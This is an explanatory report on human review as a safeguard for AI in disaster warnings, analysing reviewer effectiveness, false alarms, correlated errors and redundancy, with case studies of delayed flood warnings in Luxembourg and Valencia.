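# Human Review as a Safeguard for AI in Disaster Warning Decisions

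## How a disaster warning is decided and where the human reviewer stands

A disaster warning, such as a flood alert, wildfire evacuation order or tsunami warning, tells people that a hazard threatens them and what they should do about it. A warning decision is the choice to issue, hold back, change or cancel a public alert or evacuation order. Only alerting authorities have the legal right to send official warnings to the public. They include national weather services, state agencies and, in the United States, many county emergency offices.

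Artificial intelligence (AI) now contributes to the decision to issue a disaster warning by forecasting hazards, ranking threats and drafting messages. Its promoters usually add that a person will approve the warning before it goes out. This reviewer must approve, change or reject what the system proposes. How much protection the reviewer provides depends a good deal on where in the process the review comes and what has already happened by then.

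### From the river gauge to the front door

Suppose a river rises overnight above a small American county. River gauges, rain gauges and weather radar send in readings. Hydrologists run models that use the readings to forecast how high the water will rise and when, and forecasters at the National Weather Service decide whether to issue a flood warning. The county's emergency manager, the official who coordinates disaster planning and response, reads the forecast, may call the sheriff, and then orders an evacuation or advises an elected official to order one. Even a simple flood can involve two warning decisions, made in separate offices. Someone then writes the message and sends it out through phones, sirens and radio stations. A household that receives it will quite likely look out of the window or call a neighbour before preparing to leave.

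AI has advanced furthest in forecasting. According to SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a rapid expert review for the European Commission, AI models have outperformed the best conventional models on global weather forecasts, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. For floods, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Ethical Challenges in AI for Emergency Management*, cite Google's forecasting initiative and a type of neural network suited to hazards that develop through a sequence of readings over time. These models do best on hazards that recur often and in similar conditions. SAPEA warns that a model that forecasts well in one river basin may fail in the next because the hydrology, sensors or historical records differ. A record flood may also lie outside anything in the training data, and current models tend to be overconfident in such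 cases, though there has been some progress on rare events, at least for cyclones.

The step between the forecast and the decision is working out which streets will flood first, or which of several hundred reports matters most. In the RAND podcast *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), Glen Woodbury, a researcher at the policy institute, gave the example of a wildfire tool that might combine data on fire spread, weather, traffic, cameras and reports from the public, and flag that an evacuation is running into trouble. "The emergency manager still makes the decision," he added.

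The public is most likely to encounter AI directly at the drafting step. The environmental news outlet Grist took a real alert that a New Mexico county had sent about flooding on the San Juan River, and Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher in Albany, ran it through a model from the start-up EM1. The original alert said that the banks had been breached and the water was rising, that people should evacuate now, and that a local park was open for people, pets and recreational vehicles. It contained a spelling mistake and left out who was sending it, where the flooding was and who had to leave. Within seconds, the model produced a version with a named sender, a clear instruction and advice not to walk or drive through floodwater.

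The revised message is better, but it leaves blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates, which are most of what the county had to decide. It also omits the mention of recreational vehicles, which might matter to people who live in them. EM1 trained its model on Sutton's own research, so her good opinion of the result is not an independent test. EM1 is also the source of the claim that the model matches or beats people on most benchmarks.

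Software can then translate the approved text and send it by text message, radio and social media, but residents may still not leave. Before the mudslide that killed 23 people in Montecito, California, a few weeks after the Thomas Fire of 2017, Santa Barbara County told everyone in its "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be prepared to leave. Most of them should have left at once, but as Grist recounts, many took the notice as optional and others could not face a second evacuation in a month. People wrote, approved and delivered that message without AI.

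### How many agencies use AI, and who does the reviewing

The best American figures on emergency managers' access to AI come from Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study*, which surveyed local and state emergency managers between August 2024 and March 2025. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's results on AI. Only 11 per cent of offices had AI in house, at both local and state level. Including access through other bodies, the share was 23 per cent for local offices and 58 per cent for states. Another 37 per cent of local offices had no AI and could not obtain any. Offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to report access as those serving fewer than 50,000. In a separate survey in 2025, 79 per cent of state agencies wanted AI they were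 not yet using.

Jensen and colleagues counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support emergency management. Of these products, 53 per cent serve the response phase, which includes warnings.

These access figures are probably too low for late 2026. They are old, and Jessica Jensen says in the RAND podcast that agencies now seem to be experimenting a good deal, though she calls the evidence anecdotal. Also, 22 per cent of local offices did not know whether they had access to AI, which fits Woodbury's remark that forecasting, mapping and translation tools often contain AI that their users do not recognise. A county with no AI policy or budget may therefore still be acting on an AI forecast.

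Unofficial use makes the count even less certain. Most agencies forbid their staff to use generative AI, which produces text and images, yet the experts who spoke to Grist were certain that many emergency managers already write messages with chatbots, sometimes through personal accounts. Official use in live warnings appears much rarer. EM1 has contracts with around a hundred government agencies and school districts, and none of them has automated its extreme weather alerts. Access to AI is also only a rough indicator of its use in warnings, since an office may use it only to summarise reports. Nobody seems to have counted how many public warnings AI has helped to produce.

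Most American counties have no specialist whose job is to review warnings. More than half of local emergency management agencies have one full-time employee or none, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, according to *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026). The same person may ask the AI for a draft, approve it, answer the phone and open the shelter. The managers and experts in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops named public information and warning among their most critical functions. They also worried about a loss of oversight and about AI impairing human judgement.

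A case from 2026 shows how weak human review can be. As Hurricane Isaias threatened the Gulf Coast, a local emergency manager asked a chatbot for a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike Alabama, and published it. The graphic was wrong. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, told Grist that a meteorologist had noticed the error and called her. The manager who requested the graphic was also the person reviewing it before it reached the public. This is a second-hand account of a single incident.

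### Missed warnings, false alarms and lead time

A warning decision can go wrong in two ways. A missed warning is a dangerous event for which the warning never came or came too late to act on. A false alarm is a warning for an event that does not occur or does not threaten the people warned. Any rule for when to warn trades one error against the other. For example, a county that evacuates at the first sign of high water will rarely miss a flood but will often evacuate people unnecessarily.

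Meteorologists have a simple rule for when to warn. Let C be the cost of an evacuation, L the loss it would prevent if the flood came, and p the probability of a flood. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, so warning is cheaper whenever p is greater than C/L. If the preventable loss is twenty times the cost of evacuating, the county should act at anything above a 5 per cent chance. Near that threshold, about nineteen warnings in twenty will be false alarms, though each will have been the right decision on the evidence available. The formula leaves out warning fatigue, the tendency of people to stop responding after many alerts, which makes false alarms more harmful by an amount that is hard to estimate.

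Every step in the warning chain reduces lead time, the interval between a warning reaching people and the hazard reaching them. In an invented example, a gauge on a fast river detects a surge 90 minutes before the water reaches the first houses downstream. The model run takes 5 minutes, the forecaster 15, the emergency manager 20, the drafting 10 and the delivery 5, which leaves households 35 minutes. If AI cuts the drafting to almost nothing, they have about 45. If the manager then spends another half hour checking the forecast, they have about 15. The warning then comes too late for a family that needs 30 minutes to get out, even if the forecast was correct and the manager made no factual mistake.

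### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

"Human in the loop" is one of three phrases engineers and lawyers use for how closely a person controls an automated system. It means that the system recommends an action and nothing happens until a person approves. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, described a similar arrangement to Grist, saying he would let a chatbot draft an alert but would want to control the sending himself. So far he has used AI only for practice alerts.

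With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person watches and can intervene. A county might let software send a flood alert whenever the river passes a certain mark, with an official on duty who can stop it. This saves time, but the official has to notice that something is wrong without anyone asking them to check.

With a human out of the loop, the system acts without routine human review, though people can switch it off. Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, an article by two emergency management practitioners, describes a hypothetical example. An AI system forecasts flash flooding in a suburb and alerts residents' phones directly, while a navigation app steers them around the flooded streets. Officials are still convening when they realise that people are already leaving, and they scramble to check the routes and bring their own message into line.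 The article favours having emergency managers validate the predictions and refine the evacuation plans before the public is alerted. The scenario is only an illustration, not evidence for either approach. The article also doesn't say how long validation would take, although time is the main difficulty in a flash flood.

Research on automation separates four functions that designers can automate independently: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. "In the loop" describes only who makes the choice, so the term may apply even when machines do all the gathering and analysis. In one county, a forecaster might read the radar herself and use AI only to rank neighbourhoods, while in another the emergency manager might receive a finished alert with a button underneath. Both counties can truthfully claim a human in the loop, though the two reviewers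 have very different jobs.

SAPEA adds that the four-function scheme assumes a single operator in a stable setting. In a disaster, many people and machines work at once, and handing more tasks to AI can make their joint performance worse because people lose track of the situation and of each other. The review also says that the in-the-loop arrangement preserves human authority only as far as the person can understand and question the advice.

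### What the safeguard claims, and what would make it adequate

The usual assurance about human review is rather vague. The Markle Foundation (2026), which commissioned the RAND study, speaks of "human driven decision-making" and of keeping humans in the loop. As a claim about safety, this has to mean that a person who can reject the AI's proposal will stop its serious errors. An agency can write a rule that gives someone the authority to decide, but the rule can't guarantee that this person will catch a bad forecast at three in the morning.

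*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful standard of performance. It starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The first is causal power, a real ability to change the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes sustaining attention. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

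The county flood shows how each of these conditions can fail. An emergency manager who can cancel the official alert has little causal power if an app has already prompted half the town to evacuate. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to make a difference a "pseudo-option" and give a broken stop button as an example. The manager lacks epistemic access if they cannot tell that a gauge has stuck, or that the river is higher than any flood in the model's training data. Automation bias, the habit of following a system's output without enough independent checking, also weakens epistemic access. Self-control is at risk in someone who has been awake for thirty hours or has watched an uneventful screen for months. Intentions can also be a problem, because a reviewer who must file a report after every override may approve a doubtful output to avoid the extra work.

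All four conditions have to hold, so strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. An expert hydrologist who has no power to stop the message is not an effective reviewer, and neither is a sheriff who can stop it but does not know how the forecast was made. Time pressure is especially damaging because it reduces both knowledge and power, leaving the reviewer less chance to find out what is wrong and do anything about it.

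Sterz and colleagues make a conceptual argument, drawing on philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. They do not measure how many errors a reviewer who meets the conditions will catch. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough in a given setting. For a flood warning, an effective enough reviewer would have to stop the serious errors and still leave people time to get out.

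Evidence from real emergencies has not yet filled that gap. Researchers have extensively studied human control of weapons, automated vehicles and medical systems, but SAPEA concluded that for the different uses of AI in crisis management there appears to be "no evidence as yet on adequate control levels". It also observed that the makers and users of crisis tools do not consistently put a human in the loop or test that arrangement under stress. SAPEA's experts had less than six months and made a targeted search, so they may have missed a study. An agency that relies on human approval as its main check is, as far as anyone can tell, relying on a safeguard that nobody has properly tested for this purpose, though the missing evidence does not show that review fails.

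## What a second check can and cannot catch

Nobody has run the field trials, but we can still calculate how much a reviewer could catch by treating the AI system and the reviewer as two detectors of hazards that call for a warning. Both will miss some hazards and raise some false alarms. The result depends on how accurate each is, how their verdicts are combined, and whether they tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

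### Three rules for combining the AI and the reviewer

Under veto-only review, the AI system proposes warnings, and the reviewer sees only those warnings and approves or blocks each one. The reviewer can therefore remove false alarms but cannot catch a hazard that the system missed, and blocking a correct warning by mistake adds a new miss. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reviewer has causal power only over the warnings that the system proposes.

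Under a broader rule, the reviewer can veto the AI's warnings and also issue one the AI has not proposed, for example after a deputy phones in a report from a bridge. Under full discretion, the AI only advises. The reviewer examines every situation, considers the AI's estimate with the other evidence, and decides whether to issue a warning.

Giving a reviewer only a veto makes sense where stopping is the safe choice. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) discusses aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. The sailor has only a veto, and using it needlessly normally means that the pilot flies round and tries again. With a disaster warning, the safe choice is often to send it. A reviewer with only a veto could then block a warning that was needed, which is the worse error, but could not send one that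 the AI had wrongly withheld.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a county's AI system assesses 1,000 situations in which a creek might flood, and 20 are real hazards. The system flags 90 per cent of the real hazards and 5 per cent of the other 980 situations, which gives 18 hits, 2 misses and 49 false alarms. Nearly three quarters of the flags are false, even though the system is fairly accurate, because real floods are rare.

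Suppose the county adds a veto-only reviewer who approves 90 per cent of the true flags and blocks 80 per cent of the false ones. On average, it then sends 16.2 correct warnings and 9.8 false alarms, and misses 3.8 floods. That is nearly twice as many missed floods as without the reviewer.

Suppose instead that the reviewer can also warn unprompted. They look through the 933 situations that the system did not flag, find one of the two floods among them, and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of the rest. To compare the results, let each warning cost C and each missed flood cost L, and assume that people heed every warning and so avoid the loss.

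| Arrangement | Correct warnings | Missed warnings | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 18 | 2 | 49 | 67C + 2L |
| Veto-only review | 16.2 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 26C + 3.8L |
| Veto plus unprompted warnings | 17.2 | 2.8 | 19.1 | 36.3C + 2.8L |

The veto saves the cost of 41 warnings but adds 1.8 missed floods, so it lowers the total cost only if L is less than about 23 times C. If a missed flood costs 20 times as much as a warning, the veto reduces the county's cost from 107C with the AI alone to 102C. If a missed flood costs 100 times as much, the veto raises the cost from 267C to 406C. Letting the reviewer also warn unprompted gives the lowest cost of the three arrangements when L is between roughly 10 and 38 times C. Above that range, even this reviewer blocks too many warnings of real floods.

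The example overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that checking takes no time. A warning that the reviewer approves after the road has flooded should count as missed. The unprompted reviewer also has to examine 1,000 situations, compared with 67 for the veto-only reviewer, and few county offices have the staff for that.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of errors in American food assistance payments. It compared checking only the cases that AI flagged with checking those cases and also carrying out ordinary review of unflagged ones. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by checking flags alone and 25 reached it with both kinds of review. Raising the AI's detection rate to 100 per cent brought those numbers to 21 and 27. The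 combined policy did better at the 60 per cent rate than flag-checking alone did at 100 per cent, because there are types of error that the AI cannot detect at all. These results are modelled, and reviews of payments can be delayed more safely than flood warnings.

### When blocking a warning is worth it

The figure of 23 comes from the meteorologists' cost-loss rule (warn when the probability exceeds C/L). The reviewer in the example blocked 41 flags, of which 1.8 were real floods, so the chance of a flood in a blocked case was 4.4 per cent, or about 1 in 23. Blocking the flags was right only if C/L was higher than that. The reviewer may have been correct that a flood was unlikely in each case and still have been wrong to block the warnings.

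Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people and machines pick out rare events from noise. The theory measures a detector's accuracy (how well it tells hazards from harmless situations) separately from its bias (how much evidence it requires before it responds). Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two together. Two emergency managers could be equally good at judging whether a river will flood, yet one could send five times as many warnings because they require less evidence. More training in hydrology would do little to close that gap. The standard theory assumes that every case is either signal or noise, so it fits borderline cases poorly, such as a river that rises ankle-deep into a car park.

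The costs a reviewer feels may also differ from the costs to the public. Suppose a missed flood costs 100 times as much as a warning. If C is the cost of a warning and L is the loss from a missed flood, the county should warn at any probability above C/L, or 1 per cent. An official who was blamed for the last needless evacuation may feel the cost of a warning as ten times greater than it is. The official's threshold is then 10C/L, or 10 per cent, and they will hold back warnings for floods with a 5 per cent chance of happening, five times the county's proper threshold. (If only false warnings feel ten times as costly, the threshold is 10C/(L + 9C), or about 9 per cent.) *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that treats monitoring as a signal detection task, lists the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the factors that shape how an overseer interprets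 the evidence.

The rule is hard to apply to a bare flag, because the reviewer has no probability to compare with C/L. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that showed how likely a signal was. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring a numerical display, and the likelihood alarms could improve how they divided their attention without necessarily adding to the load. For a flood warning, the probability would also have to be roughly right, and it may not be in a record flood.

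### Why full discretion may not help

It seems natural to think that a person who sees everything, including the AI's advice, must do at least as well as the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out a model in which this need not happen. Let h be the person's accuracy alone and m the AI's. Let t be the share of correct advice that the person takes in cases where they would otherwise have been wrong, and f the share of wrong advice they take where they would otherwise have been right. The person's accuracy with advice is then

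hm + h(1 − m)(1 − f) + (1 − h)mt

The three terms cover cases where the person and the AI are both right from the start, where the person rightly rejects bad advice, and where the person corrects a mistake by following good advice.

A person who is right 70 per cent of the time might review an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. If they accept half of the AI's good advice when they are wrong and 30 per cent of its bad advice when they are right, their accuracy rises to 81 per cent, which is still 9 percentage points below the AI alone. To beat the AI, they would have to reject bad advice almost four times as readily as good advice, which requires them to be good at telling the two apart.

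*Beyond AI advice* compares this arrangement with one in which the person and the AI judge separately and a second person decides when they disagree. With the same figures, and a second person as accurate as the first, this second arrangement is 87 per cent accurate. Advice-taking performed worse in the study's data. The model shows, however, that people who can barely tell good advice from bad may do better with advice if they accept nearly all of it and the AI is much more accurate than they are. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people adjust their threshold towards an aid's verdict, but by less than they should.

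These findings apply only partly to disaster warnings. Overall accuracy counts a missed flood and a false alarm as equally bad, and a system that never warned anybody would be 98 per cent accurate in the county example. A tie-breaker also requires a second person on duty, and many local agencies don't have one. Giving the reviewer full discretion is justified only if the reviewer has information that the system lacks.

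### Errors that fall on the same cases

If either the AI or the reviewer can start a warning and neither can block one, the county misses a flood only when both miss it. Engineers can calculate this risk by multiplying the two failure rates. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of two components that each have a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. Together they appear to have a 0.00000001 chance of both failing, a ten-thousandfold improvement that no laboratory test could confirm directly. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one component's failure does not make the other's more likely.

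Independence is an optimistic assumption for two detectors that may depend on the same gauge and the same institution's habits. Let a and b be the miss rates of the AI and the reviewer, and let r be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that there is no relationship. Then

P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The first part is the engineers' product. The second is the extra risk from correlated errors, which two checks tend to make on the same cases.

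If the AI misses 10 per cent of floods and the reviewer misses 20 per cent, the square root comes to 0.12. With r at 0, both miss the same 2 per cent of floods, so the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the AI's misses. With r at 0.5, both miss the same 8 per cent, and the reviewer catches only 20 per cent of the AI's misses. With r at two thirds, the highest correlation possible with these miss rates, the reviewer catches none. In all three cases the reviewer finds 80 per cent of floods overall, so an ordinary test of their competence would give the same result.

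To find out what its reviewer adds, an agency therefore has to test the reviewer on floods that the AI missed. In the worked example, there are only two of these in every 1,000 situations, so a small county might wait years to collect enough for a decent estimate. Engineers have the same difficulty with very reliable machines, because the rate of simultaneous failure is almost impossible to establish in a laboratory, as Downer explains.

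The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shows how bad correlated failure can be. The guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason. Engineers try to avoid this by building the backup differently or, better, by giving it different inputs. Downer gives the example of US Navy navigators who compare a satellite position with bearings on known landmarks. Experiments suggest that backups with different designs are safer than identical ones but less safe than truly independent ones would be.

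In a flood, a reviewer is likely to learn more by calling somebody beside the river than by rereading the forecast that the AI has already used. The call is still not a fully independent check, because a storm that disables the river gauge may also bring down the phone lines.

Overlap between the AI's evidence and the reviewer's can mislead the reviewer as well as weaken the check. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat overlapping evidence as separate and so count the shared part twice. In the county example, a flag raises the chance of a flood from 2 per cent to 27 per cent. A reviewer who then looks at the same radar image, draws the same conclusion and treats it as new evidence would put the chance at 87 per cent. When the AI raises no flag, the same mistake makes a flood seem less likely than it is. In the model, people always benefit from the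 AI when the overlap is small, but with a moderate overlap and a weak AI, they would decide better without its advice.

### Setting the alarm to suit the person

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the machine and the person together. In the factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms they considered, an automatic monitor raises an alarm, and a human operator analyses the data, confirms or rejects the alarm, and acts. They treated the monitor and the operator as partly correlated noisy channels. Designers normally set the alarm's threshold to give the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed mathematically that this setting does not give the best performance for the alarm and operator together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload could bring large gains.

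Suppose that, in the county example, the supplier makes the AI more sensitive, so that it flags 98 per cent of floods and 15 per cent of harmless situations. The AI now misses 0.4 floods instead of 2, but the reviewer has to check 167 flags instead of 67, with about 60 per cent less time for each. If haste reduces the share of true flags they approve from 90 per cent to 80 per cent, the county sends 15.7 correct warnings, down from 16.2, even though the AI detects more floods.

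More sensitive alarms do not always have this effect. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, asked 47 people to correct passages of text with a simulated spell-checker that highlighted suspect words. They varied the passage's difficulty and the tool's threshold, and measured each person's ability. The better threshold depended on both the person and the passage. For the more able participants, the more sensitive setting reduced errors by 30 per cent on the easier passages. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them, so an agency can't choose a threshold from its reviewers' preferences alone.

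A spelling test is very different from deciding whether to issue a flood warning at night. Gadala and colleagues chose it because it was cheap, and they argue that spotting targets with an imperfect aid involves similar mental processes in many fields. They also cite a study of mammogram reading in which more false prompts led readers to miss more possible cancers in areas the computer had not marked. The general result of Sorkin and Woods seems reliable enough, but each agency would have to test its own staff with its own system to find out whether to raise or lower the threshold.

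### Can an extra check make things worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the article at length, including the three ways Sagan thought redundancy, the use of backups, could backfire.

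One problem with redundancy is common-mode error, a fault that disables all the components together. An additional engine may keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. Downer illustrates the trade-off with invented figures. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, 1 failure in 10 destroys the aircraft, and a single working engine is enough to fly on. The chance of disaster is then about 2.8 per cent with two engines and 3.9 per cent with four. The extra engines almost eliminate the risk of losing all power, but they nearly double the risk that a failing engine destroys the aircraft.

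A reviewer with a veto is like the exploding engine, because one mistake by the reviewer can block an otherwise sound warning. If the county in the worked example added a second approver with the same error rates as the first, and their errors were independent, false alarms would fall to 2 but missed floods would rise to 5.4. Missed floods would rise because both approvers must agree to a warning, even if neither is lazy or careless.

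Sagan's second mechanism, social shirking, does depend on human weakness. Unlike backup engines, people may relax when they know somebody else is also on watch. In a warning office, the reviewer may assume the model has already checked the gauges, while the model's developers may assume the reviewer will catch anything odd. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model that builds on Sagan's article, finds that because of this free-riding, adding redundancy can make a system less reliable. The effect depends on how much each person reduces their effort.

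The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the backup. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a rocket joint. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer first supported a delay, then changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second O-ring, but the cold had weakened both. Other accounts of the accident put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's gradual acceptance of abnormal results, so the case does not prove Sagan's point by itself. A warning agency would be overcompensating if it put a poorly tested flood model into service because a person would have to approve its output.

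Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance but objected that nobody had measured by how much. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every addition, the force's overall effectiveness no longer collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force quickly became almost perfectly effective as it grew. Larger teams also make it possible to require two people for any critical task, and guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight.

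Bunn's objection is persuasive, and Sagan's own figures are less discouraging for a warning office than they first appear. If any one guard can stop an attack, those figures give 75 per cent protection with one guard, 84 per cent with two and slightly less with three. An AI system and one reviewer correspond to the two-guard case, so even with a good deal of shirking, a second detector that can raise the alarm by itself should be worth having, provided that its errors are not too closely correlated with the first's. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a generic security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in a real control room.

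Dulac and colleagues argue that redundancy protects against random failures but not against design mistakes, and that it works best in fairly simple systems whose parts do not depend closely on each other. Most software accidents begin when people misunderstand what the software should do, and the program then does exactly what its programmers intended. A flood model built without knowledge of a new dam gate might run perfectly and still mispredict flooding in the valley below. A reviewer who confirms that the model is working normally won't find that error, though one who knows about the gate might.

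Bunn proposed measuring these effects through the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, with people outside the guard force designing them. A warning agency could similarly give reviewers old cases that include floods the model missed. Bunn expected such tests to understate shirking, because guards know when a test is under way. Reviewers will probably also check a screen with no alerts more carefully in a drill than on an ordinary night.

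## Why officials delay or withhold warnings

The reviewer in the county example blocked one correct warning in ten, for unspecified reasons. Real officials also delay or withhold warnings, and many of their reasons have little to do with how well anyone interprets data such as river levels. In four recent disasters, in Luxembourg, Spain, California and Texas, official warnings came late or missed many of the people in danger, even though someone had already seen signs of the threat. These were failures of human warning decisions, but none tested a person reviewing an AI system's proposals, so they don't show how often such a reviewer would fail.

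### The pressures on a warning official

Officials are tempted to wait for certainty because early forecasts are uncertain. Forecasters run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs that produce extreme rain indicates how likely it is. A week ahead, perhaps one run in five shows it. By the time nearly all of them do, the rain may have started. As Da Costa (2026) points out in *Why Do Disasters Still Happen, Despite Early Warnings?*, acting early therefore almost always means acting without certainty. Under the cost-loss rule, an official may need to warn at a probability of 5 per cent, so waiting to be sure sets the threshold many times too high.

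Agencies can also build delay into their plans by allowing an evacuation only after a river passes a set level. Such thresholds help people coordinate and prevent needless disruption, but they "embed a structural preference for certainty", Da Costa writes in an article on the University of Reading website.

Blame for false alarms also discourages officials from issuing warnings. An official who orders an evacuation can be blamed if nothing happens, while one who holds back is unlikely to be questioned if the storm passes, as most storms do. Craig Fugate, a former head of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), argues in The Alerting Authority's podcast episode *Why Emergency Alerts Fail* that emergency managers are so afraid of mistakes that they have become "mic shy". He thinks some choose text services that residents have to sign up for, instead of the system that reaches every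 phone in an area, partly because a mistake then reaches fewer people. When he was a county official, he sent a chemical warning over cable television, and a lot of people yelled at him after the equipment locked up during a World Series play-off game. Fugate's explanation is based on long experience rather than measurement.

Some officials also fear that a blunt message will cause panic, so they soften it or wait. Others are unsure whether the decision is theirs. In Luxembourg, municipalities are responsible for preparing for floods, and a national fire and rescue corps is responsible for responding to them. *Warning cultures in practice* (Da Costa, Cloke and colleagues, 2026) reports that this division makes it unclear when one should hand over to the other. It also found, in a focus group with officials in one municipality that had flooded, that frequent low-level alerts had tired them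 and eroded their trust.

That weariness is related to another pressure, the expectation that the next event will resemble earlier ones. People who work beside a river that floods every few years know a good deal about moderate floods but may never have seen one that reaches the upstairs windows.

### Luxembourg, July 2021

In mid-July 2021, a slow-moving storm system flooded parts of Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and Luxembourg. The flooding was Luxembourg's costliest disaster on record, with more than 6,500 homes flooded and over €145 million in damage, though the prime minister said nobody had been seriously harmed. In *Signals without action*, Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the warnings from archived forecasts, official bulletins and the government's internal review.

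The repeated model runs showed the danger early. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has an index that compares these runs with what its model normally produces for the place and time of year. A value of 0.5 is a moderate signal of extreme weather, and 0.8 is a very strong one. For Luxembourg, the index passed 0.5 by 9 July and reached 0.8 by 11 July, about three days before the flood.

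The warning rules did not include this index. Only MeteoLux, the national weather service, could issue weather warnings. Its red level required more than 45 millimetres of rain in six hours or 80 in a day at a single station, Findel airport, and the standard forecasts for Findel stayed in the orange range. On 14 July the station measured 74.2 millimetres in twelve hours, which broke its daily record going back to 1947 but did not reach the red level. About 12 kilometres away, Godbrange recorded 105.8 millimetres in a day, the highest total ever measured in the country. Some of the agricultural service's more than 35 weather stations also passed the red threshold, but their readings did not count under the rules.

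MeteoLux issued a yellow rain warning at 9 am local time on 13 July and an orange one at 9 am the next day. The water agency, responsible for flood warnings, issued a yellow alert at 4.30 pm on 13 July, an orange one for the south at 2 pm on 14 July and a national red one at about 7.20 pm that day. Flooding had begun in the early hours of 14 July. A scheduled alert on the government's emergency phone app never reached users because a security certificate had expired.

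Even a red alert did not start a national response by itself. The water agency had to notify the High Commissioner for National Protection, whose office assessed the situation. Only the prime minister could activate the Crisis Unit, which first met at midnight.

Of the possible pressures to delay warnings in Luxembourg, waiting for certainty has the most support, and it came more from the rules than from anyone's character. A forecaster who followed the plan without fearing blame or panic would probably have issued much the same weather warnings. The low alert level may also have reassured the public. On the evening of 13 July, a television presenter told viewers that foreign services were talking about 100 litres per square metre, but that Luxembourg was still only at yellow.

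Da Costa and colleagues relied on documents, which seldom record officials' fears. Luxembourg commissioned no independent inquiry and, according to a French government review, refused or did not answer requests for information. The chronology therefore depends heavily on the Luxembourg government's account.

Earlier alerts might not have been enough either. Services in neighbouring countries issued red alerts on 13 July, but more than 180 people died in Germany, where over 30 per cent of people surveyed afterwards said they had received no alert.

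### Valencia, October 2024

The floods of 29 October 2024 killed 233 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The regional government could send a message to every phone in an area through a system called ES-Alert. It did so at 8.11 pm, after the Poyo ravine had overflowed into the towns south of Valencia city.

The forecast was public. Spain's weather agency had a red warning in force that morning, and the University of Valencia had suspended all its activities, according to Crónica Económica. Onda Cero's *Macrocausa de la DANA* reports that the emergency phone line received 19,821 calls that day, peaking at around 5 pm.

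Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, gave the fullest inside account of the delay. He was legally required to tell the truth when he testified to an inquiry of the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house of Spain's parliament. The timeline below combines his testimony with the findings of the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, and press accounts of the case.

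| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 pm | Cars float in the streets of Utiel, an inland town |
| Before 3 pm | Firefighters leave the Poyo ravine, where they had been watching the water |
| About 5.15 pm | Suárez proposes a mass phone message for people stranded in Utiel |
| About 5.40 pm | Suárez proposes a message about the Forata dam, telling people to go to high ground |
| 6.38 pm | The control room receives an agreed text telling people to stay at home |
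| 7.54 to 8.08 pm | The regional president's chief of staff sends messages opposing a stay-at-home order |
| 8.11 pm | The alert goes out and advises people to avoid travelling |
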